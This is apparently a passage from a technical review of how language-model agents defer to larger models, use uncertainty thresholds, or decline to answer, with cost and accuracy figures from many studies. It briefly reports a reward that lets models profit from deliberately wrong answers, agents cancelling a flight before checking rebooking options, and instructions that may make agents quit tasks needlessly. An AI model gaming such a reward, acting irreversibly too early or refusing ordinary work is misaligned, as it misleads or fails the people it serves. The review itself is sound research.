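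For factual questions, their supervised labels came from the small model's own performance. The language model inside the assistant answered each training question three times, and the researchers used the results to decide whether the assistant should learn to answer or to call. They then applied GRPO with groups of four. A correct direct answer earned 1, a correct answer after a call earned a fixed amount $k$ between 0.65 and 0.90, and any wrong answer earned 0. If the assistant is right with probability $p$ alone and $q$ after a call, it should call when

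$$p < kq.$$

GPT-4o correctly answers 93% of the questions in the TriviaQA benchmark. When $q$ equals that average, the threshold for $p$ is 0.61 for $k = 0.65$ and 0.84 for $k = 0.90$. As in EdgeWise, a call that ends in failure incurs no penalty.

The deferral rate here is the share of questions on which the assistant called GPT-4o. The fourth column gives the estimated accuracy if the assistant called GPT-4o equally often but on randomly chosen questions, assuming that it always repeats GPT-4o's answer correctly.

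| Benchmark | Assistant alone | GPT-4o | Random calls | Trained calls | Deferral rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Questions | 77.0% | 88.0% | 78.8% | 79.7% | 16% |
| Web Questions | 65.2% | 80.8% | 69.4% | 71.5% | 27% |
| TriviaQA | 68.5% | 93.2% | 74.7% | 80.2% | 25% |
| HotpotQA | 23.6% | 63.2% | 47.9% | 46.1% | 61% |
| HaluEval | 31.1% | 53.6% | 44.4% | 43.9% | 59% |

The assistant calls GPT-4o more often on the benchmarks it finds harder. Within each benchmark, its choice of which questions to call on is clearly better than chance for TriviaQA but no better than chance for HotpotQA and HaluEval. This is partly because it doesn't always repeat GPT-4o's answers accurately. But GPT-4o also fails on many of those questions, and the ones the assistant finds hardest may be hard for GPT-4o too. The labels recorded only whether the assistant was right, so they didn't indicate where a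 call would help most. Reinforcement learning could correct this in principle, but it only slightly improved the assistant's ability to identify its own likely errors.

On customer-service tasks, the assistant was rewarded for completing the task and for avoiding invented facts and breaches of company policy. Another score started at 1 and fell by 0.2 each time GPT-5.2 replied without using a tool, because Yu and colleagues treated such calls as needless. This score had half the weight of the others, so each needless call reduced the reward by 0.1 until the score reached zero. The deferral rate in the next table is the share of the assistant's turns in which it deferred to GPT-5.2.

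| Version | Tasks completed | Deferral rate | Calls that led to tool use | Rate of invented facts | Policy compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 57% | 48% | 88% | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| The same, forced to call every turn | 65% | 100% | 71% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Rewards for completion and safety | 63% | 72% | 79% | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| The same, with deductions for needless calls | 64% | 63% | 85% | 0.72 | 0.67 |

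The final version completed almost as many tasks as the one that called on every turn, with 37% fewer calls. But the deductions also brought back many of the invented facts. The rate of invented facts had been 0.77 with a reward for completion alone, so the deductions undid about two thirds of the reduction from the safety reward. Yu and colleagues describe the loss of safety as slight. One possible cause is that the deduction for unnecessary help also applies when the assistant checks something with GPT-5.2 that needs no tool, such as how to interpret a company rule, which can discourage useful checks.

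### Tokens, money and delay

Huang and colleagues state that RelayLLM reduces cost by 98.2% compared with an equally accurate router that assigns questions at random. Such a router would have to send about 60% of questions to the large model. With RelayLLM, the large model writes 1.07% of the tokens, which is 98.2% less than 60%. This figure leaves out the tokens that the large model reads. If it writes 20 tokens in the middle of a 1,000-token answer, it writes 2% of the answer but first has to read the 500 tokens before the call. Reading is faster than writing because the model can process many tokens at once, but it takes about as much arithmetic per token, so the large model does roughly half as much computation as it would for the whole answer.

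The number of calls can also be a misleading measure of cost. In EdgeWise, the reviewer's feedback cut the number of calls by 35%, but the bill rose by 3% because the average call became more expensive. Shi and colleagues suggest that the harder steps need more reasoning tokens. Their bills also leave out the cost of running the small model.

Monetary savings depend heavily on caching, in which the provider stores text it has already processed and charges less for reading it again. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that caching the fixed instructions at the start of an agent's prompt cut costs by 41% to 81%, depending on the model. According to *TurnCost* (2026), a strong model with the text already in its cache may be cheaper than a weaker one that has to read everything afresh, but several routing studies, including the one that introduced MTRouter, ignore caching when they calculate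 costs.

Suppose a task has 40 steps. Each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, and the acting model writes 200 of them. The large model costs \$2 per million tokens read, \$0.10 per million read from its cache, and \$10 per million written. The small model is free to run and calls the large one at every fourth step.

| | Large model at every step | Large model at every fourth step | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
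| Without caching | \$1.64 | \$0.44 | 73% |
| With caching | \$0.23 | \$0.12 | 50% |

Caching lowers the cost of both arrangements, but it saves more when the large model works alone, because the large model then rereads the history at every step. A study that ignores caching will therefore overstate the percentage saved by calling the large model less often.

Switching between models can also cause delay. *Dynamic Mixed-Precision Routing for Efficient Multi-step LLM Interaction* (2026) estimates that reading takes 31% to 54% longer over a task than with one model if the incoming model rereads everything at each switch. In those tests, the difference was less than two seconds per task. *GlimpRouter* (2026) reports that with caching, a switch takes about as long as writing a few tokens.

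Even short waits matter in conversation. Yu and colleagues compared their assistant, SALMONN-duo, with MoshiRAG, which calls its fallback on almost every factual question. When the fallback took 1.5 seconds to answer, MoshiRAG was more accurate than SALMONN-duo on all five benchmarks. At 2.5 seconds, MoshiRAG was less accurate on all five, while SALMONN-duo's accuracy hardly changed. Yu and colleagues report that SALMONN-duo is more accurate on average over three delays, but this advantage would disappear with a fast enough fallback.

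Delegating to a small model can lower the bill but make tasks slower. In *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026), a large model leads the task and hands searching and testing to a small one on the user's own computer, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Neither model needs extra training. On 50 long coding tasks, the large model solved 29 with or without this help. The help cut its bill from \$2.11 to \$0.70 per task, with caching in both cases, but the typical task took 38 minutes instead of 25. Much of the saving came from a short instruction to the large model to work economically, which cut the bill by 40% even without the small model. Comparing against a large model with ordinary instructions can therefore overstate the savings from delegation.

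Training also costs money. Shi and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning on 40 data-centre processors for 175 updates, each based on 16 attempts at each of eight tasks. That makes 22,400 attempts, many of which included calls to a large model. On Terminal-Bench, the finished agent spends \$57 on calls for every \$33 it saves. If the training attempts used calls at the same rate and price, the agent would have to work through about 38,000 tasks to save as much as those calls cost. The large model used in training, Kimi-K3, may be cheaper than GPT-5.5, but the estimate leaves out the cost of the processors and the reviewer.

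### Other models, tasks and software

Huang and colleagues tested whether their deferral policy works with other large models by replacing the 8-billion-parameter model after training. A 14-billion-parameter model gave slightly lower accuracy, even though it is more capable. The small model has to continue from the larger model's text, and it was trained on only one model's style. When the small model called a model no larger than itself, it still did better than when its calls were blocked, which again suggests that blocking calls disrupts its answers.

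The policy transferred to other subjects. After training only on mathematics, the small model scored 59.0% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The version trained without calls scored 49.8%, and the large model alone scored 66.5%.

EdgeWise transferred better between large models. The agent trained with Kimi-K3, and all its results come from tests with GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. With Claude Opus 4.8, it solved about three percentage points fewer tasks than the large model alone on each benchmark, but cost 34% less on Terminal-Bench and 63% less on SWE-ReBench. It also worked with three agent programs it had not trained with. Given three attempts per task, it came within 3.4 percentage points of GPT-5.5 in each program, at 25% to 46% lower cost. The policy may transfer well because a general habit, such as calling the large model for difficult edits, is useful with any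 strong model. All three large models are far more capable than the small one, so these tests don't show what would happen with a fallback that is weak at editing.

Cui and colleagues tried to prevent their router from depending on particular models. During reinforcement learning, they hid the models' names and reshuffled the labels for each task, so the router had to evaluate each model from its output. A small model that always calls the same large one does not get this training.

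## Deferring by an uncertainty threshold instead of training

Shi and colleagues needed thousands of task attempts to teach their small model when to call a larger one. A designer can skip this training by having the model defer whenever an uncertainty score exceeds a threshold. This works only if the score tends to be higher where the model's decisions are worse, and the designer still needs some way to choose the threshold.

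### What a language model's probabilities reveal

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested whether these probabilities reflect the chance that an answer is right. They gave 14 chat models multiple-choice questions from five datasets, about 600,000 prompts in total, and recorded the probability each model assigned to the letter it chose.

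Most of the models were overconfident, meaning their answers were right less often than the probabilities implied. More accurate models were not noticeably better calibrated. But right answers still tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 50%, and scores that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would give 100%. GPT-4 Turbo answered 87% of the questions correctly and had an AUROC of 86%, while Falcon 7B answered 29% correctly and had an AUROC of 52%. More accurate models generally had higher AUROCs, with some exceptions. For example, Mixtral was more accurate than Llama 3 8B (69% against 59%) but had a lower AUROC (62% against 71%).

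A tuned threshold can work even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate, as long as answers with higher probabilities are more likely to be right. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 0.99, and 60% of the time when it gives 0.95. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and declining scores 0, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above two thirds. A designer who took the probabilities literally would let the model answer in both cases, and would lose an average of 0.2 points on each answer at 0.95. By testing the model on questions with known answers, the designer would find that the threshold belongs between 0.95 and 0.99. Plaut and colleagues chose thresholds using only 20 such questions, and the models' scores improved substantially, both when a wrong answer lost 1 point and when it lost 2.

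The threshold is right only for the penalty it was tuned with. If a wrong answer lost 20 points, the model in the example should decline at 0.99 too, because answering would be worthwhile only with a more than 95% chance of being right. Nobody could work that out from 0.99 alone, because that score is not calibrated.

The miscalibration seems to come from the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chat assistant. Plaut reports that in a later version of the study, which covered 15 models, the ones without this fine-tuning were well calibrated. He concludes that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty but does not erase it. He notes that multiple-choice questions don't reflect how people use language models, which increasingly carry out multi-step tasks.

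### Scoring a whole action

An agent's action, such as "open drawer 2", usually consists of several tokens, so their probabilities have to be combined into one score. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, compared three ways to do this. If an action has $L$ tokens, $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token given everything before it, and $H_i$ is the entropy of the model's whole distribution at that point, the scores are

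$$U_{\text{SP}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_i, \qquad U_{\text{PPL}} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_i, \qquad U_{\text{MTE}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} H_i.$$

They are called sequence probability, perplexity and mean token entropy, and for each, a higher score means more uncertainty. (Perplexity normally means the exponential of $U_{\text{PPL}}$, which ranks actions in the same order.) The table compares a short action that has one doubtful token with a long action that has no especially doubtful token. Its entropy values are for a model that considers only one alternative to each token.

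| | Short action | Long action |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.9 for each of eight tokens |
| Probability of the whole action | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Sequence probability score | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Perplexity score | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Sequence probability ranks the long action as more uncertain only because it has more tokens. The other two scores average over tokens and rank the short action as more uncertain. Entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. If the remaining 0.4 at the doubtful token were divided equally among four alternatives, the short action's mean token entropy would rise to 0.78, but its other two scores would not change.

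### ReDAct: a threshold on the small model's action

At each step in ReDAct, the small model writes out its reasoning and then proposes an action. If the action's uncertainty score is above the threshold, the large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead.

To decide whether to score the action or the reasoning, Piatrashyn and colleagues ran the small model Qwen3-80B on 100 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. GPT-5.2 labelled each of the 2,411 steps as helpful or unhelpful. The three uncertainty scores had AUROCs of 68% to 71% when computed on the action and 60% to 68% on the reasoning, so the researchers used the action. Methods that generate several answers and measure how much they differ did slightly worse and need more computation.

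The researchers set the threshold on the same 100 runs without calling the large model. They treated every observed score as a possible threshold and kept the one that would have brought the average closest to five calls per run, or about a fifth of the steps. This procedure needs no labels for right and wrong actions, but it only controls how often the agent defers and does not check whether five calls are worth making.

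The next table shows the share of runs that succeeded with Qwen3-80B as the small model. In the MiniGrid task, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. In the random condition, the agent deferred with a fixed probability at each step.

| Environment and large model | Small model alone | Random deferral | Perplexity threshold | Large model alone | Calls per run with the threshold |
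|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 77.0% | 80.8% | 78.3% | 3.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-480B | 68.3% | 76.0% | 79.0% | 79.3% | 2.9 |
| MiniGrid, GPT-5.2 | 85.5% | 93.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% | 3.5 |
| MiniGrid, Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 92.5% | 4.0 |

The agent deferred to the large model on about 15% of steps, less often than planned. The large model's actions change which situations the small model meets next, and the calibration runs did not include this effect.

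This was enough to match the large model on ALFWorld and to close about 70% of the gap on MiniGrid with GPT-5.2. Most of the improvement came from having the large model available at all, since random deferral alone raised success on ALFWorld from 68.3% to 77.0%. The perplexity threshold added another two to four percentage points. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but the threshold did better in all four comparisons.

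With GPT-5.2 as the large model, the ALFWorld test cost \$16.25, compared with \$9.22 for the small model alone and \$45.21 for GPT-5.2 alone. Nearly half of the \$16.25 went to the small model, which reasons at every step, including those it hands over. With Llama 3.3 70B as the small model, the saving over GPT-5.2 alone fell from 64% to 32%, because Llama costs much more to run. All these figures are based on the full price for every token read, so the percentage saved would probably be smaller with caching.

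On ALFWorld, most calls to the large model came late in the run. Piatrashyn and colleagues attribute this to the small model becoming more uncertain as it gets further off course. Late calls cost more because the large model has to read a longer history, and random deferral cost \$2.10 less for about the same number of calls. The CoinRun agents that asked for help only at the wall had a similar problem.

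Using one threshold for a whole run also assumes that a given score means the same thing at every step. Lin and colleagues found that agents could become overconfident late in long runs, and that averaging over all steps hid this. They estimated confidence from the agents' own responses, so the result may not apply to perplexity, but it is a reason to check thresholds separately for early and late steps.

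The threshold worked less well when the small model was very weak. On MiniGrid, deferral doubled Llama 4 Maverick's success rate, but the combination was poor value compared with the other systems tested. The model deferred at an almost even rate throughout the run, which the researchers attribute to it being too bad at the task for its confidence to be a useful signal. This fits Plaut and colleagues' finding that weak models' probabilities are a poor guide to which answers are right.

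### ASK: when the fallback gives bad advice

In *When to ASK* (2026), Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues used language models of different sizes as the fallback for an agent that had learned to play FrozenLake by reinforcement learning. In this game, the agent has to cross a grid to a goal without falling into a hole. The language models had no training on the game.

To measure the agent's uncertainty, the researchers ran its network 100 times on the same observation, switching off a random 20% of its units each time. They calculated epistemic uncertainty from how much the runs disagreed and aleatoric uncertainty from the average entropy within each run. The agent consulted the language model when the sum exceeded a threshold. But the sum is simply the entropy of the averaged probabilities:

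$$U_e + U_a = H(\bar p), \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i.$$

If half of the runs give left a probability of 1 and the other half give right a probability of 1, the sum is 0.69. The sum is also 0.69 if every run gives left and right equal probability. The threshold therefore treats the two cases the same, although the first is disagreement that more training might resolve and the second might be a choice between two equally good routes.

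The researchers tuned a separate threshold for each language model and map size. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent reached the goal. In the last two columns, an agent trained on 8×8 maps played on smaller ones.

| Language model (parameters) | 8×8 maps | 4×4 maps | 7×7 maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 billion | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion | 79% | 37% | 10% |
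| 3 billion | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| 14 billion | 77% | 7% | 0% |
| 32 billion | 79% | 95% | 58% |
| 72 billion | 79% | 95% | 68% |

No language model helped on 8×8 maps. The agent consulted the 32-billion-parameter model on 43% of steps but never changed its move as a result. The 3-billion-parameter model made the agent worse. Success fell from 79% to 71%, which could be chance with 100 runs per condition, but on the maps used for tuning it fell from 75% to 48%. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models also reduced success on those maps, to 65% and 63%.

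Tuning the thresholds partly made up for bad advice. On average, the tuned thresholds were about twice as high for the models with 3 and 14 billion parameters as for the one with 72 billion, so the agent consulted the weaker models only when it was more uncertain. Tuning a threshold on results therefore adjusts for the fallback's average reliability, but it can't help the agent predict which pieces of advice will be bad.

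On the smaller maps, the agent's uncertainty was above the threshold at every step of the final tests. The success of the two largest models there is therefore evidence that they can navigate when given the agent's suggested move and a description of the nearby squares, but not that using the threshold leads the agent to consult them at the right moments. Monteiro and colleagues report that language models acting alone almost always failed, but they tested this on the original, larger maps.

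### Estimating what advice would change

An uncertain agent doesn't need help if all its likely moves are equally good. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replaced the uncertainty score with an estimate of how much advice would improve the outcome. Before each possible call, their system predicts what the language model might reply and what the agent would then do. If $\hat p(y)$ is the predicted probability of reply $y$, $d(y)$ the move the agent would make after it, $a_0$ the move it would make without advice, and $Q$ the estimated future reward, the value of asking is

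$$\hat\Delta = \sum_y \hat p(y)\,Q(s,d(y)) - Q(s,a_0).$$

The agent defers to the fallback when $\hat\Delta - \beta \ge c$, where $c$ is the penalty for deferring and $\beta$ is a safety margin for errors in the estimate $\hat\Delta$.

For example, suppose an agent that is still exploring is about to try a move with an estimated value of 0.50. By its estimate, the language model will suggest the same move with probability 0.8 and a move worth 0.60 with probability 0.2. Only the second suggestion would change the agent's move, so the expected gain from advice is $0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.02$. If this gain must exceed the penalty for a call by a margin of 0.005, the agent should ask when the penalty is less than 0.015.

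After asking for advice, the agent runs a separate check and makes the suggested move only if a pessimistic estimate of that move's value is close to the highest optimistic estimate for any move. In a test with deliberately corrupted advice, this check let through about 47% of the bad suggestions and 65% of the good ones.

Shihab and colleagues tested the method on two tasks in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, while the agent was still learning. The table shows the average reward and the total number of calls over 60 episodes, averaged over 20 training runs, with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. A 7-billion-parameter model gave almost the same results.

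| When the agent asks | GoToObj reward | Calls | GoToLocal reward | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| Uncertainty is high | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| Estimated value exceeds the price | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

On GoToObj, the agent earned more reward by estimating the value of advice than by using the uncertainty threshold, and it made about a seventh as many calls to the language model. On GoToLocal, neither method improved on never asking. The comparison also puts the uncertainty threshold at a disadvantage, because Shihab and colleagues say that the agent's uncertainty exceeded it in almost every state. With a better-tuned threshold, the agent would have made fewer calls, and that alone could have raised the reward because this language model's advice was often bad.

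Further tests suggest that the number of calls mattered more than their timing. When another agent made the same number of calls at random moments, the value-based method was significantly better in only one of four comparisons. It was never significantly better than making the same number of calls early in each episode.

Estimating the value of advice seems to be the hard part. In a small artificial task where the exact value was available for calibration, the method closed 47% of the gap to an agent with ideal advice while asking about once in eight episodes. In BabyAI, the margin $\beta$ was meant to cover the estimation error 90% of the time. It covered the error in only 47% of the cases where the estimate favoured asking, or 85% after separate calibration for those cases. A margin large enough to satisfy the theory was so wide that the agent never asked. The agent also made 90 calls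 on a task it could already solve without help.

Shihab and colleagues ran a pilot test of distribution shift by moving the goal partway through training. By then, the agent had used nearly all its allowed calls, so the test could not show whether the method adapts. The rule compares each call's value with the penalty for making it but doesn't account for whether the same call would be worth more later. An agent with a limited number of calls can therefore run out before conditions change.

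### Comparison with trained deferral

A threshold takes much less preparation than a trained policy, but it can adapt to fewer things.

| | Uncertainty threshold | Estimated value of advice | Deferral policy trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Uncertainty scores from some trial runs, or a few labelled cases | Predictions of replies and their effects; a simulator that can restart from the same state to calibrate the margin | Many runs with a reward and an available fallback |
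| If the price of a call changes | Choose a new threshold | Enter the new price | Retrain, unless the policy receives the price as an input |
| If the fallback changes | Choose a new threshold | Learn to predict the new replies | Usually retrain |
| If the fallback is weak on certain cases | Cannot single them out | Can avoid them if the predictions are accurate | Can learn to avoid them |

The direct comparisons of the two approaches come from robotics. Singh and colleagues' trained policy clearly beat a confidence threshold, but Jiang and colleagues' trained policy did only slightly better in simulation than fixed thresholds that used the same predictions.

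None of the language-model studies described here compares a trained deferral policy with an uncertainty threshold. Piatrashyn and colleagues compared their threshold with random deferral. RelayLLM and EdgeWise were compared with routers and other methods, but not with a threshold on the small model's token probabilities. Adding one to the EdgeWise comparison would be fairly easy, since the small model already produces those probabilities. Giving the threshold and the trained policy the same budget for calls would show how much of EdgeWise's result depends on training.

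## Agents that stop or decline to answer

A language model that is unsure of an answer can call a larger model, or it can reply "I don't know" and stop. That reply is a halting fallback. It doesn't have to be more competent than the agent, so it is available even when nobody could do better. It takes almost no compute, but it leaves the question unanswered.

### When stopping is safe

When an agent acts in the world, whether it can stop safely depends on what it has already done. A surgical robot that refuses to make the first incision leaves the patient as they were, apart from the delay, but if it stops with an artery open, the patient may die. Declining to answer a quiz question doesn't carry this risk because it changes nothing in the world.

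The penalty for stopping therefore has to vary with the state. With the earlier penalties of 9 for a mistake and 0.2 for stopping, the robot should stop before the operation if its chance of success is below 88%. If the penalty for stopping with the artery open is 5, the threshold falls to $(9-5)/10$, or 40%. A robot with a 60% chance of success should therefore refuse to begin, but should carry on if it discovers those odds only after opening the artery. Closing the wound before stopping would be better still, but that takes skill, so an unskilled agent can safely rely on halting only when leaving things as they are does no harm.

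Some situations also get worse while nobody acts. For example, a caller with chest pain needs an ambulance even if the agent is unsure of the address.

Language-model agents often stop too late. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Models cancelled the flight, found no suitable replacement, and reported that the rebooking had failed. This left the user without a flight, although the models could have checked for seats first.

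Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is feasible, and the other contains a single change that makes it wrong to act, such as a missing detail or a conflict between two records. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts on the first task and declines the second, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero. Of the 17 models they tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. In 97 of the pairs, the reason to decline emerges only after the agent has started using its tools, so it has to check for problems before it makes changes.

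### Telling language models that they may quit

The simplest way to let an agent fall back on stopping is to mention that option in its instructions. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 language models on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which another language model simulates tools such as a bank account or a smart lock. In each task, the user means no harm but leaves something important out of the request. A language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

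The researchers compared the benchmark's usual instructions with two additions. In the first, they told the agent that it could quit at any time. In the second, they told it that it must quit if every available action might cause harm, if it needed more information to act safely, or if it knew too little to judge the consequences. They also told it not to quit while it could still take a definitely safe action or safely gather more information.

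In one task, the user asks the agent to send their whole Bitcoin balance to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the usual instructions, the agent sent the money to the first address. With the first addition, it noted the ambiguity and sent the money anyway. With the second, it stopped and asked which address to use.

The table shows the average changes relative to the usual instructions. The deferral rate is the share of tasks on which the agent quit.

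| Models | Addition | Safety | Helpfulness | Deferral rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | May quit | +0.17 | −0.01 | 10% |
| All 12 | Must quit if unsafe | +0.40 | −0.03 | 25% |
| Six proprietary | May quit | +0.22 | −0.07 | 19% |
| Six proprietary | Must quit if unsafe | +0.64 | −0.10 | 39% |
| Six open | May quit | +0.12 | +0.05 | 2% |
| Six open | Must quit if unsafe | +0.15 | +0.04 | 10% |

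The proprietary models responded much more strongly. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks under the second addition, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. Llama 3.1 8B never quit. Average helpfulness fell only slightly, partly because the open models rarely quit and became slightly more helpful, but GPT-4o's helpfulness fell by 0.31. Most models also started with a helpfulness score of about 1, which is unsatisfactory under the scoring guide, so their scores had little room to fall.

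The experiment did not test a safety instruction that leaves out quitting. The second addition tells the agent to be careful as well as to quit, so the 0.40 can't be credited to quitting alone. Quitting also can't explain all of Qwen 3 8B's gain under the first addition, where it quit only 4 of the 144 tasks. Even if each of those had gone from 0 to 3 for safety, its average would have risen by 0.08, but it rose by 0.33. The rest must come from chance or from more careful behaviour on tasks the agent did not quit.

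The safety score also covers only the risks of the tool calls an agent makes, so an agent that refused to send an ambulance in ToolEmu's emergency-dispatch system could get a perfect score. Since every task is risky and underspecified, the experiment does not measure how often these instructions would make an agent quit ordinary tasks unnecessarily.

Telling a model the penalty for a mistake seems to have less effect. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 models mathematics, medical and science questions, allowed them to decline, and stated a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is more than 99%. The models typically declined less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. Bonagiri's second addition may have worked better because it describes situations in which to quit,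 so the model doesn't have to estimate a probability, but the tasks were also very different.

The best way to get an agent to stop depends on the model. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents with a search tool on questions that the available documents did not answer. For three of the agents, an instruction raised the share of questions they declined from 24.4% to 32.3%, while a search tool that refused to return results raised it to 83.7%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined more often with the instruction (17.3%) than with the refusing tool (3.2%). *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that, without enforcement, agents rarely stopped searching even after judging a failing source's results useless five times.

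One agent in *Search Engines Never Say No* declined to answer in under 1% of episodes, no matter what the tool did. It had been trained with a reward for exact answers and no reward for answering "unknown".

### Rewarding a model for declining

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, changed that reward. They trained language models on factual questions with

$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ 0 & \text{if the model declines,} \\ -1 & \text{if the answer is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

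A model that is right with probability $p$ earns $p-(1-p) = 2p-1$ on average by answering, so declining, which earns 0, is better when $p$ is below 50%. If declining earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, as in the comparison version, answering would be better whenever the model had any chance of being right.

Training used GRPO, which compares the reward for each response with the average for a group of responses to the same question. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and declining 0, so declining is better than average when the group has more wrong answers than right ones. Training therefore makes declining more likely on those questions and less likely on questions the model usually gets right, without anyone labelling which questions the model knows.

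The next table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, when the model is given web pages. R-Tuning is a supervised method that labels questions "I don't know" if the model failed them in all of 256 attempts, then trains the model on the resulting data.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised training on answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
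| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, declining earns −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

TruthRL gave 3.7 percentage points fewer right answers than the version that earned −1 for declining, but 20.1 points fewer wrong ones, so it declined mostly where it would have been wrong. Without the web pages, TruthRL was right slightly less often than the untrained model (38.7% against 40.1%) but wrong much less often (16.3% against 44.5%).

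Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining, which moves the threshold.

| Reward for declining | Declining pays below | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for declining from 0 to 0.5 lowered the share of right answers by 6.1 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 3.6. If the two models are otherwise equally capable, about 63% of the extra questions declined would have been answered correctly. This fits the theory well, since the extra questions declined should be those with a 50% to 75% chance of a right answer.

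Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of zero for declining to answer is best, but they score models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is what training with that reward maximises. For a user who values "I don't know" at half a point, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 scores higher, at about 52 compared with about 49 for the model trained with zero.

Mohamadi and colleagues varied the loss for a wrong answer instead. If that loss is $\lambda$ and declining earns nothing, declining pays when

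$$p < \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

which is 50% for $\lambda = 1$ and 91% for $\lambda = 10$. On competition mathematics problems, a model trained with $\lambda = 0$ gave wrong answers 11.4% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$ this fell to 6.25%, and the model still got 87.6% right. With $\lambda = 10$ it fell to 2.75%, but the share of right answers fell to about 63%. They had to train a separate model for each loss, because a single model that read the loss in its prompt adjusted only weakly. The household robot's preference setting had avoided this kind of repeated training.

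*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a method that replaces the endings of failed attempts at a problem with refusals, because a reward can't reinforce refusals that never occur in training. A refusal earns 0 and the original wrong conclusion earns −1, so the model is trained on a direct comparison between giving up and persisting after the same reasoning.

### Scoring stated confidence

A model can also state how confident it is and leave the decision to somebody else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a method they call RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence $\hat p$ between 0 and 1. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

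$$r = z - (\hat p - z)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the error in a probability forecast. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = p^2 - (\hat p - p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability $p$ that the answer is right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

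A reward that scores only confidence can favor deliberately wrong answers. Wei and colleagues list an earlier method, SaySelf, whose reward is $1-2(\hat p - z)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns 0.5, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 1. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models may exploit rewards of this kind.

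RLCR never teaches a model to decline, because the expected reward for answering, $p^2$, is never below zero. A designer has to add a cut-off after training, such as $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, but can change it for a new $\lambda$ without retraining. The cut-off is only as reliable as the model's calibration. On HotpotQA, the dataset used in training, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, and accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On six unfamiliar datasets, the gap fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still too large for a 91% cut-off to be of much use.

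Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models on the mathematics problems with one trained in the style of RLCR. The two approaches did equally well when errors were not penalized. When errors were penalized, the models trained to decline did better, especially when the penalty was high. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the confidence approach by also using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

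### Finding the cautious action in an unfamiliar situation

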